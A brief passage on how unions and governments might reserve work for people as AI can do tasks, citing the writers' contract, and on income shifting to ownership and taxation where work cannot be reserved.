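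Unions and governments could reserve some tasks for people, as the writers' contract partly does. This can work even if a machine can do the tasks, as long as customers can't easily go elsewhere. But a studio outside the contract could generate its scripts with AI, and audiences might not mind. Where people can't or don't want to reserve the work, their share of income would depend on ownership and taxation.
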